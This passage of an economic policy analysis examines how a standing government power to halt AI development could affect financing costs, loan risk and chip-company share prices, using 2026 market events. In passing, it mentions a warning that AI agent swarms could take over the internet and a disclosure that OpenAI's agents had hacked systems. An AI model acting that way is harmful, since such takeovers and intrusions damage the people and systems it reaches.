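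For cloud companies, Commerce's low estimates imply a fixed cost of about $8,100 a year plus $39 for each new foreign customer, leaving resellers aside. A company that adds 100 such customers a year would pay $120 for each, and one that adds 100,000 would pay $39. The smaller company would pay more per customer, but only $12,000 a year in total.

Commerce refused to exempt small providers because attackers would use them. With such an exemption, a developer could also evade a halt by renting chips from many small providers without being identified. Governments could instead exempt small rentals and check everyone who rents many chips, whatever the provider's size. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost $17.5 million, so a thorough check costing $1,000 would add less than 0.01 percent to the bill. Providers would have to share records to catch a customer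 who split a large rental among them.

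## How a standing power to halt could change the cost of investment

Investors want a higher return on assets that someone may switch off. A power to halt could therefore make data centers more expensive to finance even if no government ever used it, and this indirect cost could exceed what governments and companies would spend on the halt-readiness infrastructure.

### The extra return for halt risk

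If a halt has probability h in any year and would destroy a share L of an asset's value, the asset loses hL of its value each year on average. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average result, needs about hL of extra annual return to compensate. If h is 2 percent and L is 50 percent, the extra return is one percentage point, or $100 million a year on a $10 billion data center. Quarterly inspections of 500 data centers cost about the same in the earlier example. One percentage point on the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to invest in 2026 would be $9.6 billion a year.

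Nobody appears to have published an estimate of h or L, so these figures are illustrations. They also measure the whole risk of a halt, while the cost of halt-readiness comes only from the change in that risk. Governments can already stop some AI work without a registry or halt law, as Washington did with its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that investors had to consider whether the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for such orders.

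Real investors would probably want more than hL, because they could not spread this risk: a halt would hit chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers on the same day. According to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, seven technology companies that depend on the AI boom make up 35 percent of the US stock market. If investors weighed each dollar lost in a halt as heavily as $1.50 lost at another time, the one point would become 1.5.

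Longer-lived assets are also more likely to face a halt. If the chance of a halt is 2 percent a year, it is about 8 percent over a chip's four-year useful life and 33 percent over the 20-year life of a building or power plant. Owners can rent a building to other tenants, so L may be smaller for buildings.

### Why investors might wait

Some investors would delay instead of asking for a higher return. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the standard theory. When a company can postpone an investment but cannot recover the money once it is spent, the chance to wait for news has value. Investing today gives up that value, so a project has to do more than break even.

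Suppose a $10 billion data center will be worth $11.5 billion if Congress rejects a strict halt law and $7 billion if Congress passes one, and Congress will decide within a year. If the chance of the law is p, building now earns an average profit of $1.5 billion − p × $4.5 billion, which is positive if p is below 33 percent. But a company that waits for the decision can avoid the $3 billion loss by not building if the law passes. If waiting cost nothing, any chance of the law would make waiting the better choice.

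In the Carnegie Endowment's model, opening a data center a year late reduces its value by more than 5 percent, which would be about $575 million here. Given that loss, the company should build at once if p, the probability of the law, is below about 16 percent, and wait if it is higher. A milder law raises this threshold. If the site would still be worth $9 billion under the law, the company should wait only if p exceeds about 37 percent.

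A halt would make an investment in chips harder to reverse, because it would hurt every likely buyer at once and the owner could not count on a good resale price.

Competition pushes companies to build sooner. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that too little computing could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. Anthropic orders capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Lenders and pension funds don't face the same competition and can wait more easily.

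Waiting also makes sense only if the investor will learn something. A settled law with a steady 2 percent yearly chance of a halt would raise the required return, but waiting another year would reveal little. A bill that might pass gives investors a much better reason to wait. Investment delays would therefore probably be worst while lawmakers debated the power. They could ease once lawmakers settled the terms, though a later Congress could change them. "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election," a Wall Street executive told Axios in *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026).

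### How readiness could lower the risk

The opposing argument is that governments frightened by AI will act whether or not they have prepared, and will do more damage if they haven't. The Institute for Progress expects the public to demand action if serious risks appear, and worries that the result could be haphazard or even "draconian", such as a ban on AI data centers. A government with monitoring in place could instead stop one kind of research and let the rest continue.

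Under this argument halts might become likelier, because they would be easier to order, but each would destroy less. Suppose that without preparation h is 2 percent and L is 60 percent, so investors need 1.2 points of extra return. If readiness raised h to 3 percent but cut L to 30 percent, they would need only 0.9. The difference would save $30 million a year on a $10 billion site. The extra return in percentage points for other combinations is:

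| Yearly chance of a halt | L = 60% | L = 50% | L = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If L fell from 60 to 30 percent, the chance of a halt, h, could double before investors were worse off. If L fell only to 50 percent, they would be worse off if h rose from 2 percent to above 2.4 percent. Small changes matter at the scale of the industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment from 2026 to 2031 will total about $7.6 trillion, according to R&D World, a trade publication. On that sum, 0.3 percentage points would be $23 billion a year, although the true figure would be lower because many early chips would have worn out by 2031.

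Crude bans are a real possibility. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) notes that in July 2026 New York became the first state to enact a moratorium on new data centers. It also estimates that projects cancelled over three years because of local opposition were worth at least $85 billion. Local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to CFO Brew's *Data center risks are becoming painfully clear* (2026). The law firm Troutman (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would stop new construction until, among other conditions, affected communities could approve or reject projects and developers used union labor.

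Most of this opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise, which a chip registry would not address. Readiness could therefore prevent only the bans that come from fear of AI itself. Such bans may become more common, but the New York moratorium is weak evidence that they will.

The June order against Anthropic suggests that unprepared governments act bluntly, since American customers lost access too. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research and that he expected another order within weeks. Yet the lasting damage looks small. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144 percent in the quarter that contained most of the shutdown and 47 percent in the next, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Demand was booming and older models stayed available, so a longer or wider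 halt would have cost far more.

The argument that readiness raises risk therefore assumes that officials would be much more willing to order a halt once it is easy, and that an easy halt would destroy nearly as much value as an improvised one. The argument that readiness lowers risk assumes that governments would have acted anyway and that investors believe the limits on the new power. A promise to use the power narrowly would do little to reassure investors if the next administration could drop it.

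Readiness could also reduce losses that h leaves out, because an AI disaster would destroy a great deal of value even if no government ordered a halt. If a disaster would wipe out the whole investment, and readiness cut its yearly chance from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, the required return would fall by 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, R&D World reports. The company said this while preparing to sell shares, although a halt would hurt it more than most companies.

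### Who would hold the loss

Debt decides how a loss divides between the owner of a data center and its lenders. Suppose the owner of a $10 billion site put in $3 billion and borrowed $7 billion. The owner loses first, and lenders lose only what is left over:

| Value destroyed | Owner's loss | Lenders' loss | Owner's extra return at h = 2% | Lenders' extra return at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
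| 15% | $1.5 billion | None | 1.0 point | None |
| 30% | $3 billion | None | 2.0 points | None |
| 50% | $3 billion | $2 billion | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 60% | $3 billion | $3 billion | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |

Cutting L, the share of value lost in a halt, from 60 to 30 percent would fully protect the lenders but would not help this owner, who would lose the whole $3 billion either way. Rules that limit the damage from a halt would therefore help the heaviest borrowers most, by keeping their loans cheap.

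Neoclouds are the clearest example of how a standing power to halt could raise the cost of borrowing. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent on 96 percent of its debt because lenders rely on its customers' strong credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. That gap reflects worry about AI businesses in general, and halt risk would add to it. If a halt let customers cancel their contracts, even the cheaper loans would lose the protection of those customers' credit.

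Hyperscalers could absorb large losses because they have other businesses. JPMorgan found that they paid an average of 1.48 percentage points more than the benchmark rate in October 2026, with the strain concentrated in weaker suppliers, according to *AI信贷悖论* ("The AI Credit Paradox"), an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site. Hyperscalers are also partly protected by customers who have promised to pay whether or not they use the computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft on such terms. That protection depends on Anthropic being able to pay.

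In early November 2026 Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, and a week later raised the figure to $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If its revenue stopped but every payment stayed due, and payments after the first year were spread evenly, that money would last about 20 months, not counting other expenses. Customers could leave much sooner, since about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

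A halt order might excuse some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total either depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as regulatory approvals, or comes with termination rights. Suppliers and their lenders would lose whatever Anthropic no longer had to pay. Anthropic also warns that some suppliers may deliver late, or not at all, if outside financing becomes scarce or more expensive. A higher premium for lenders could therefore slow a developer that had borrowed nothing itself.

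In a halt, chipmakers would lose future orders, and some would also lose money on chips they had already sold. The financial news site Forkast describes $71 billion of debt that pays for chips Anthropic leases. The borrowers are special-purpose vehicles, companies created to own particular assets, which buy Google's chips and rent them to Anthropic. For roughly $30 billion of the debt, the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' later value. If a halt made used chips worthless, Broadcom would have to pay out on that guarantee.

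Some of the remaining loss would reach people outside the AI industry. Technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-center spending off their balance sheets in under two years, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* lists insurers, pension funds and retail investors among those exposed to such deals. Ramzanali makes the same point about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), since much of that money belongs to retirement accounts and life insurance plans.

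### Ways to make a halt cost less

Trigger rules define when a government may act. The Institute for Progress wants governments to set the thresholds for slowing AI research in advance, after careful analysis. A clear rule lets investors estimate h, but a badly chosen one could raise it. If officials had to order a halt whenever models reached a certain level of ability, and models were sure to reach it within three years, a halt within that time would be certain. A rule that required an actual incident would make halts rarer, but governments could act only after the harm had occurred.

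The length of a halt matters more for chips than for most assets because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a chip lasts four years and its earnings fall 30 percent a year, in line with Alexander's figure for the price of chip performance. It would earn 39 percent of its lifetime total in the first year. A new site that stood idle for its first three months would lose about 10 percent of its earnings, while one idle for its first two years would lose 67 percent. A law under which each order lapsed after 90 days unless Congress renewed it could therefore cut L sharply, if investors expected most orders to lapse.

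Letting companies keep running existing models during a halt (permitted inference) would reduce the loss further. In the example, a one-year halt that left half the site's earnings intact would cost 20 percent of lifetime earnings instead of 39 percent. At h = 3%, investors would need 0.6 points of extra return instead of 1.2.

It is hard to know whether half the earnings would survive. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If a halt ended all research and the company moved that computing to customers, it would have about five times as much computing to sell them. Prices would probably fall, especially if its rivals did the same. But existing chips would gain value if governments also stopped the production of new ones, so the owners of data centers might lose little while chipmakers lost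 most of their sales.

Compensation would lower investors' L, the share of their investment lost in a halt, by moving losses to taxpayers. If L is 60 percent and the government pays half, investors lose 30 percent. If h, the annual chance of a halt, is 3 percent, the government's expected bill for a $10 billion site would be $90 million a year. A government that had to pay would have a reason not to order frivolous halts, but it might also hesitate over a necessary one. Companies sure of being paid might build more than they otherwise would, which would increase the bill.

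Without a special law, American owners could expect little compensation for a halt. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Owners would have a stronger claim if a permanent halt left a data center worthless. Ramzanali, writing about a market crash, opposes bailing out AI companies and wants any relief to bring public benefits such as government shareholdings. Ramzanali also proposes turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud. If the government bought them at a price fixed in advance, that would also limit owners' losses after a halt.

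Private insurers are unlikely to cover the losses from a halt, because every policyholder would claim at once. Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That warning concerns accidents, but a halt would present insurers with the same problem. The United States faced a similar problem after the September 11 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government now pays 80 percent of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, with a yearly limit of $100 billion on the program. A halt that destroyed half of one year's investment by the nine large cloud companies would cost about $480 billion.

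### Moratoriums and phase-outs in other industries

The closest American precedent is the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling, which followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon rig that April. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt, which affected 33 exploratory wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June, the department issued a new one in July, and it lifted the ban early, on October 12. A federal interagency report that September estimated the moratorium would cut drilling companies' spending by about $1.8 billion and temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

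Existing wells kept producing during the ban, as existing AI models might keep running under a halt on training. But drilling did not resume when the ban ended, because companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and few had the equipment. On February 28, 2011, the department approved the first new deepwater well of the kind it had stopped, so the wait for a permit lasted about as long as the moratorium. Rules and equipment agreed beforehand could have shortened the stoppage, which supports the argument for preparation.

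The dollar figures apply less well to AI chips, because a chip that sits idle for nine months loses a large part of its useful life. Oil left in the ground for nine months is still there afterward, and a few rigs moved to other countries to work.

Germany's nuclear exit shows what happens when a government settles compensation only after ordering a shutdown. The government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed itself, closed eight reactors and set deadlines for the other nine. Power companies sued, and press reports put their combined claims at up to €19 billion. The Constitutional Court upheld the exit in 2016 but ruled that the companies were entitled to compensation for some investments made in reliance on the extension, and for some electricity that an earlier law had allowed them to produce. In March 2021 the government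 agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion, RWE €880 million and two other companies the rest.

The court protected money that companies had spent in reliance on a government promise. Under halt-readiness laws, investors would have been warned that a halt was possible, so AI companies that built afterward might have a weaker claim to compensation. Such a law could therefore raise L unless it also fixed a payment schedule. American courts would apply different rules, but they also consider what an owner had reason to expect.

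Germany followed the other course with coal. Its 2020 phase-out law, which ends coal power by 2038, came with €4.35 billion for two lignite companies, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. The companies knew roughly what they would get, and in return they gave up the right to sue. But the European Commission spent more than two years examining whether RWE's share was too generous, since some of the plants might have closed anyway, before approving it in December 2023. A compensation schedule for AI chips would be even harder to set in advance, because their value changes so fast. A formula based on purchase price and age would be simple. If it reduced a chip's value by 30 percent each year, the owner would receive $3,430 for every $10,000 spent on a three-year-old chip.

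## How markets have reacted to talk of slowing or stopping AI

Market prices offer a partial check on the previous section's assumptions about the chance of a halt and the loss if one happened, because investors who come to fear a halt sell shares in the companies it would hurt. Nobody appears to have published a formal study of how markets react to halt-readiness laws. The nearest thing to a test came in September 2026, when the leaders of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown and chip shares fell the next trading day.

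### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and so what it would have returned on the day without the news. The abnormal return is the difference:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1 percent, and α is its average daily drift, which is close to zero. If a share with a β of 2 falls 5 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its expected return is about −2 percent and its abnormal return is about −3 percent.

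The abnormal return measures the effect of the news only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened that day. It also doesn't separate how likely investors think a halt is from how much they think it would cost. A 3 percent fall could mean that investors see an extra 6 percent chance of the company losing half its value, or an extra 30 percent chance of it losing a tenth.

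Chip shares also move a lot for reasons unrelated to talk of slowing AI. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the main measure of American-listed chip shares, lost 12 percent in two sessions in early July 2026 as investors moved money into software, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). Assuming a chip share's abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points a day, a one-day abnormal fall has to exceed about 6 points to stand out from chance.

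A 6 percent fall in a share's price would correspond to a sizable increase in halt risk. Suppose a share is worth next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, and that the gap is 4 percentage points. A 6 percent fall then means investors want about 0.26 points of extra return. If a halt would destroy half the share's value, its yearly chance must have risen by about half a percentage point. A law that raised the chance by less than half a point could have no visible effect on one company's shares the day it passed.

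### September 14, 2026

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Over the weekend, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

Asian markets reacted first. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo, and South Korea's main index fell 3.3 percent as Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix declined (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). In Europe, the chip-equipment maker ASML fell 6 percent, according to *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026), which puts SoftBank's loss at 13 percent.

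In New York, the Philadelphia index was down almost 6 percent by late morning. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Nvidia was down more than 3 percent and that Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5 to 6 percent. Neoclouds were also falling. But Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down about 1.6 percent.

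By the close, AMD had recovered some of its loss, while Marvell had fallen further. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, ended down 0.5 percent, though more of its shares rose than fell. The table uses only closing prices and gives two rough abnormal returns, one assuming that a share normally moves as much as the S&P 500 and the other assuming that it moves twice as much.

| Shares | Change at the close | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
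|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| AMD | about −4% | −3.5% | −3% |
| Micron and Sandisk | about −5% | −4.5% | −4% |
| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials | −7.1% to −9.7% | −6.6% to −9.2% | −6.1% to −8.7% |
| Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe | +5.3% to +7.8% | +5.8% to +8.3% | +6.3% to +8.8% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta | +12% to +14% | +12.5% to +14.5% | +13% to +15% |

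The figures for Arm's group and for the three cybersecurity companies in the last row come from APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) ("US Exchanges Close with Contained Losses"). The News International reports that Nvidia fell 3.3 percent.

Nvidia is so large that its own fall lowers the benchmark. If it made up 8 percent of the S&P 500, it would account for more than half of the index's loss that day. Measured against the other 499 companies, its abnormal return would be about −3.2 percent.

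Chip companies in America, Asia and Europe fell together while most of the American market rose. This is better evidence of a market reaction than the falls in Nvidia and AMD shares alone, which were small enough to happen on an ordinary day.

### Why suppliers fell and some of their customers rose

A slowdown would reduce chipmakers' orders but leave their customers with more cash. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned 2026 investment by a tenth, they would keep more than $70 billion that would otherwise have gone to their suppliers.

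Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the day's prices reflected the possibility that, if AI progress slowed, the largest cloud companies could stop adding capacity and keep earning from what they already had. "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have," he predicted. Amazon did something similar when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged.

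Dan Ives, a technology analyst, doubted that total spending would fall. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing down, and that the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised $5 billion.

In Ives's view, a slowdown would mostly help the followers at the leaders' expense, and chipmakers would still have customers. That fits the gains at Meta and at the software companies, whose shares had dropped earlier on fears of AI-powered competitors. It doesn't fit the fall in chip shares, which Luria's account explains better. Both views have more trouble explaining Amazon. It sells computing to Anthropic under a long contract, but so does Google, whose contract is larger and whose shares rose.

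Neither analyst expected an immediate halt. Luria said the AI companies had announced no moratorium on training and that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". APA reported that Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies. But he doubted that a massive slowdown would follow, since the leading developers had only recently launched large infrastructure projects. Investors may therefore have been pricing in a small chance of a large loss, which would explain why Nvidia fell by only 3 percent.

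### Oil, bond yields and an expected rate rise

Investors also had other bad news that day. An attack had put an important Saudi oil pipeline out of service for weeks, and Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that Wednesday at 88 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

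Higher interest rates, rather than Amodei's essay, could explain part of the fall in chip shares. They should hurt AI companies more than most, because investors expect much of those companies' profit to come years from now and because many data centers are financed with debt. But higher rates should have hurt software shares for the same reason, and those rose. The ten-year yield also ended the day at 4.98 percent, only 0.02 points above Friday's level.

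The next day, Brent rose 2.9 percent and the ten-year yield climbed to 5.04 percent, its highest since 2007, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). Both increases were larger than Monday's, and the S&P 500 fell 0.45 percent, almost the same as on Monday. Yet AI shares were holding steadier in early trading, according to AP's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026). Oil and interest rates therefore probably explain little of Monday's gap between chip shares and the rest of the market.

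Amodei justified his call for a slowdown by warning of AI-run attacks, so market reactions to the call and to the warning are hard to separate. Cybersecurity shares rose 12 percent or more, which looks like a response to the warning. Investors also learned that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance to cash in its investment. SoftBank's loss is therefore poor evidence of how investors would react to a slowdown.

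### The weeks that followed

Chip shares recovered within a few weeks, then fell much further for other reasons. On October 15 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was at its lowest in nearly a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). It had been falling since October 6, so it must have risen between mid-September and October 6.

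The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell 15.7 percent over eight straight sessions, from 13,217.82 on October 6 to 11,137.29 on October 16. It was the index's longest losing run since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500 lost only 1.6 percent between October 6 and October 19. The chip index's slide drew attention to the cost of financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026), and the ten-year yield had reached 5.15 percent.

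One could argue that talk of slowing AI had a lasting effect and added to October's fall, because a lender who doubts future demand for chips is likely to ask for more interest. Event studies can't settle this, since they become less reliable with each day after the news. But the day after the mid-September fall, Bank of America's Vivek Arya wrote that there were "no signs of slowing in customer orders" and raised a forecast of the 2030 chip market from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

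### Three events closer to a power to halt

The September calls came from companies, whereas halt-readiness concerns what governments could do. The US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models is a closer comparison, but Anthropic had no public share price at the time, and its listed shareholders were too large for the effect to show in theirs. For example, if Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and a $4 trillion company owned a tenth of it, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost that company $10 billion, or 0.25 percent of its own value. Chip shares were also unsettled before the order, having dropped on June 4 after a historic rally (Capelouto, 2026, *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*).

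Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in its November stock offering knew that a government order had shut off two of its models in June. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, compared with nearly $1 trillion around the time of the order. The risk of another order did not keep buyers away, though it may have lowered the price they would pay.

The introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 is the closest of these events to halt-readiness, but it is a poor test of how markets would react. Most bills never become law, so introducing one only slightly changes the odds of a halt. OpenAI had also disclosed its agents' hacking two days earlier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. Chip shares were already volatile because investors were questioning high valuations and whether AI spending would last, according to Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch.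 What's next?* (2026).

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, "Anthropic Soars 16% Despite Slowing AI Development"). The S&P 500 rose 0.65 percent that day, so the abnormal return was about 15 percent, assuming a β of 1. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, starting November 19, which was too few to estimate Anthropic's real β.

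Some of that gain may reflect trust in a company that put safety first. But the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, so bargain hunters may have bought. Reports had also spread that Anthropic had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. Investors may have taken these reports as evidence of its models' capabilities, and cybersecurity shares rose 8 to 12 percent. A company that delays its own training can also resume whenever it likes, unlike one under a government order.

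The reaction of chip shares is more informative. The Philadelphia index rose 2.74 percent and Nvidia 1.37 percent, although a customer had just postponed a large training run. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in the same essay, asked for laws "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. Such laws would create a standing power to halt some training. If investors had thought the proposal both likely to pass and ruinous for chipmakers, chip shares should have fallen. Investors may have thought it unlikely to pass. Amodei also called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which may have reassured them.

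### What lenders charge

Debt prices should be a better guide than share prices to the risk of a halt, because lenders don't share in the profits if AI does well and care mainly about disasters. Traders can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, which pays out if the company defaults. The price is a yearly percentage of the insured debt. Dividing it by the share of the debt that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default.

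In July 2026 the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record 0.82 percent of the amount insured, after $750 billion of AI deals revived fears that the company was financing its own customers, according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). That price implies a default chance of about 1.4 percent a year, on the conventional assumption that lenders would lose 60 percent in a default. On November 25 prices for Nvidia, CoreWeave, Oracle and others set new records, according to 经济观察网's *黄仁勋回来了，英伟达的信用担保风险还在* (2026) ("Jensen Huang Is Back, but Nvidia's Guarantee Risk Remains"). Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost as much as 15.34 percent a year, which implies a default chance of about 26 percent a year on the same assumption.

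The price of CoreWeave's swaps rose by 2.09 percentage points that day. If a halt law raised the yearly chance of a halt by one percentage point, and lenders would lose half their money in a halt, the law should add about half a point to the price. That is roughly a quarter of the day's rise, which happened without any halt law. Half a point would still cost CoreWeave about $52 million a year on the $10.3 billion it borrowed in the third quarter of 2026.

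The swap prices reflect a fear that AI companies have borrowed too much. CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter and took in less than $2 billion from its operations. A halt would make that problem much worse, so halt risk and ordinary credit risk are hard to separate. Nvidia is exposed to both because it backs some of its customers' debts.

That dependence became obvious in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned less than two weeks later. Investors had worried that Nvidia would support fewer data-center deals without him, according to Nolan's *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on the day he returned, about nine times their percentage loss on September 14. They fell sharply again the next day, as did Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end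 sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). An event study of any halt proposal that month would have to account for swings of this size.

### What companies disclose

Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the main risks to investors. These disclosures show how a halt could cause losses, but they give no probabilities, and lawyers have reason to list every danger in case shareholders sue. A buyer of Anthropic's shares therefore cannot tell from its filing how large the company thinks each risk is.

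Figures for guarantees and commitments are more useful. As of October 25, 2026, Nvidia had promised to cover up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion related to a single data-center project in Ohio. 经济观察网 points out that if demand for computing fell, Nvidia could lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time. A halt could cause both in a day, and investors can roughly estimate that exposure even if they have no idea how likely a halt is.

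### Older evidence from export controls

Export controls are the best historical guide to what happens when a government stops chip sales, although they block only particular buyers and leave the rest of the market open. On April 15, 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold inventory and supplier commitments. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some materials.

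Nvidia's shares fell 6.9 percent the next day, while the S&P 500 fell 2.2 percent. The abnormal return was about −4.7 percent with a β of 1, or −2.5 percent with a β of 2. Nvidia was then worth about $2.7 trillion, so the loss was roughly $70 billion to $130 billion, at least 12 times the expected charge. Most of the loss came from sales investors no longer expected, since Nvidia said in May that it would lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. The estimate is rough because a warning from the Federal Reserve's chair about tariffs also hurt shares that day. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025.

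*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a New York Fed staff report, gives more reliable evidence because it averages over many events. It examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The average supplier's abnormal return was about −2.5 percent, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. Bank lending to them, their profits and their employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, which suggests that a rule can cost more than its text implies when companies also avoid business it allows.

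These suppliers lost customers. A registry or an inspection would not stop any sales, so most of the losses that Crosignani and colleagues measured are costs of activating a halt rather than preparing for one.

### From a slowdown to readiness

The September prices give a rough ceiling on how much readiness would affect chipmakers, under the strong assumption that a halt-readiness law would raise the expected chance of a halt by no more than the AI leaders' calls did. Readiness should then cost Nvidia's shareholders no more than the stock's abnormal loss of up to 3.2 percent. Under the valuation used earlier, that loss equals about 0.13 percentage points of extra required return. On a $10 billion data center, this would be $13 million a year, far less than the $100 million in the previous section's example.

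The ceiling could be too low, because a law would last, while Monday's fear seems to have faded by early October. Other factors also support chipmakers' shares, such as demand that exceeds supply, and a neocloud with heavy debts would probably suffer more than Nvidia. The ceiling could also be too high, because September's fall was partly a reaction to oil prices, interest rates and the danger of AI-run attacks. If a prepared government would order milder halts, the effect on share prices might even be positive.

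There is fairly good evidence that serious talk of a slowdown hurts chipmakers' shares relative to the market. Shares in the large buyers of chips were not hurt the same way in September, so a single risk premium for the whole AI industry would be misleading. No event isolates the effect of halt-readiness itself.

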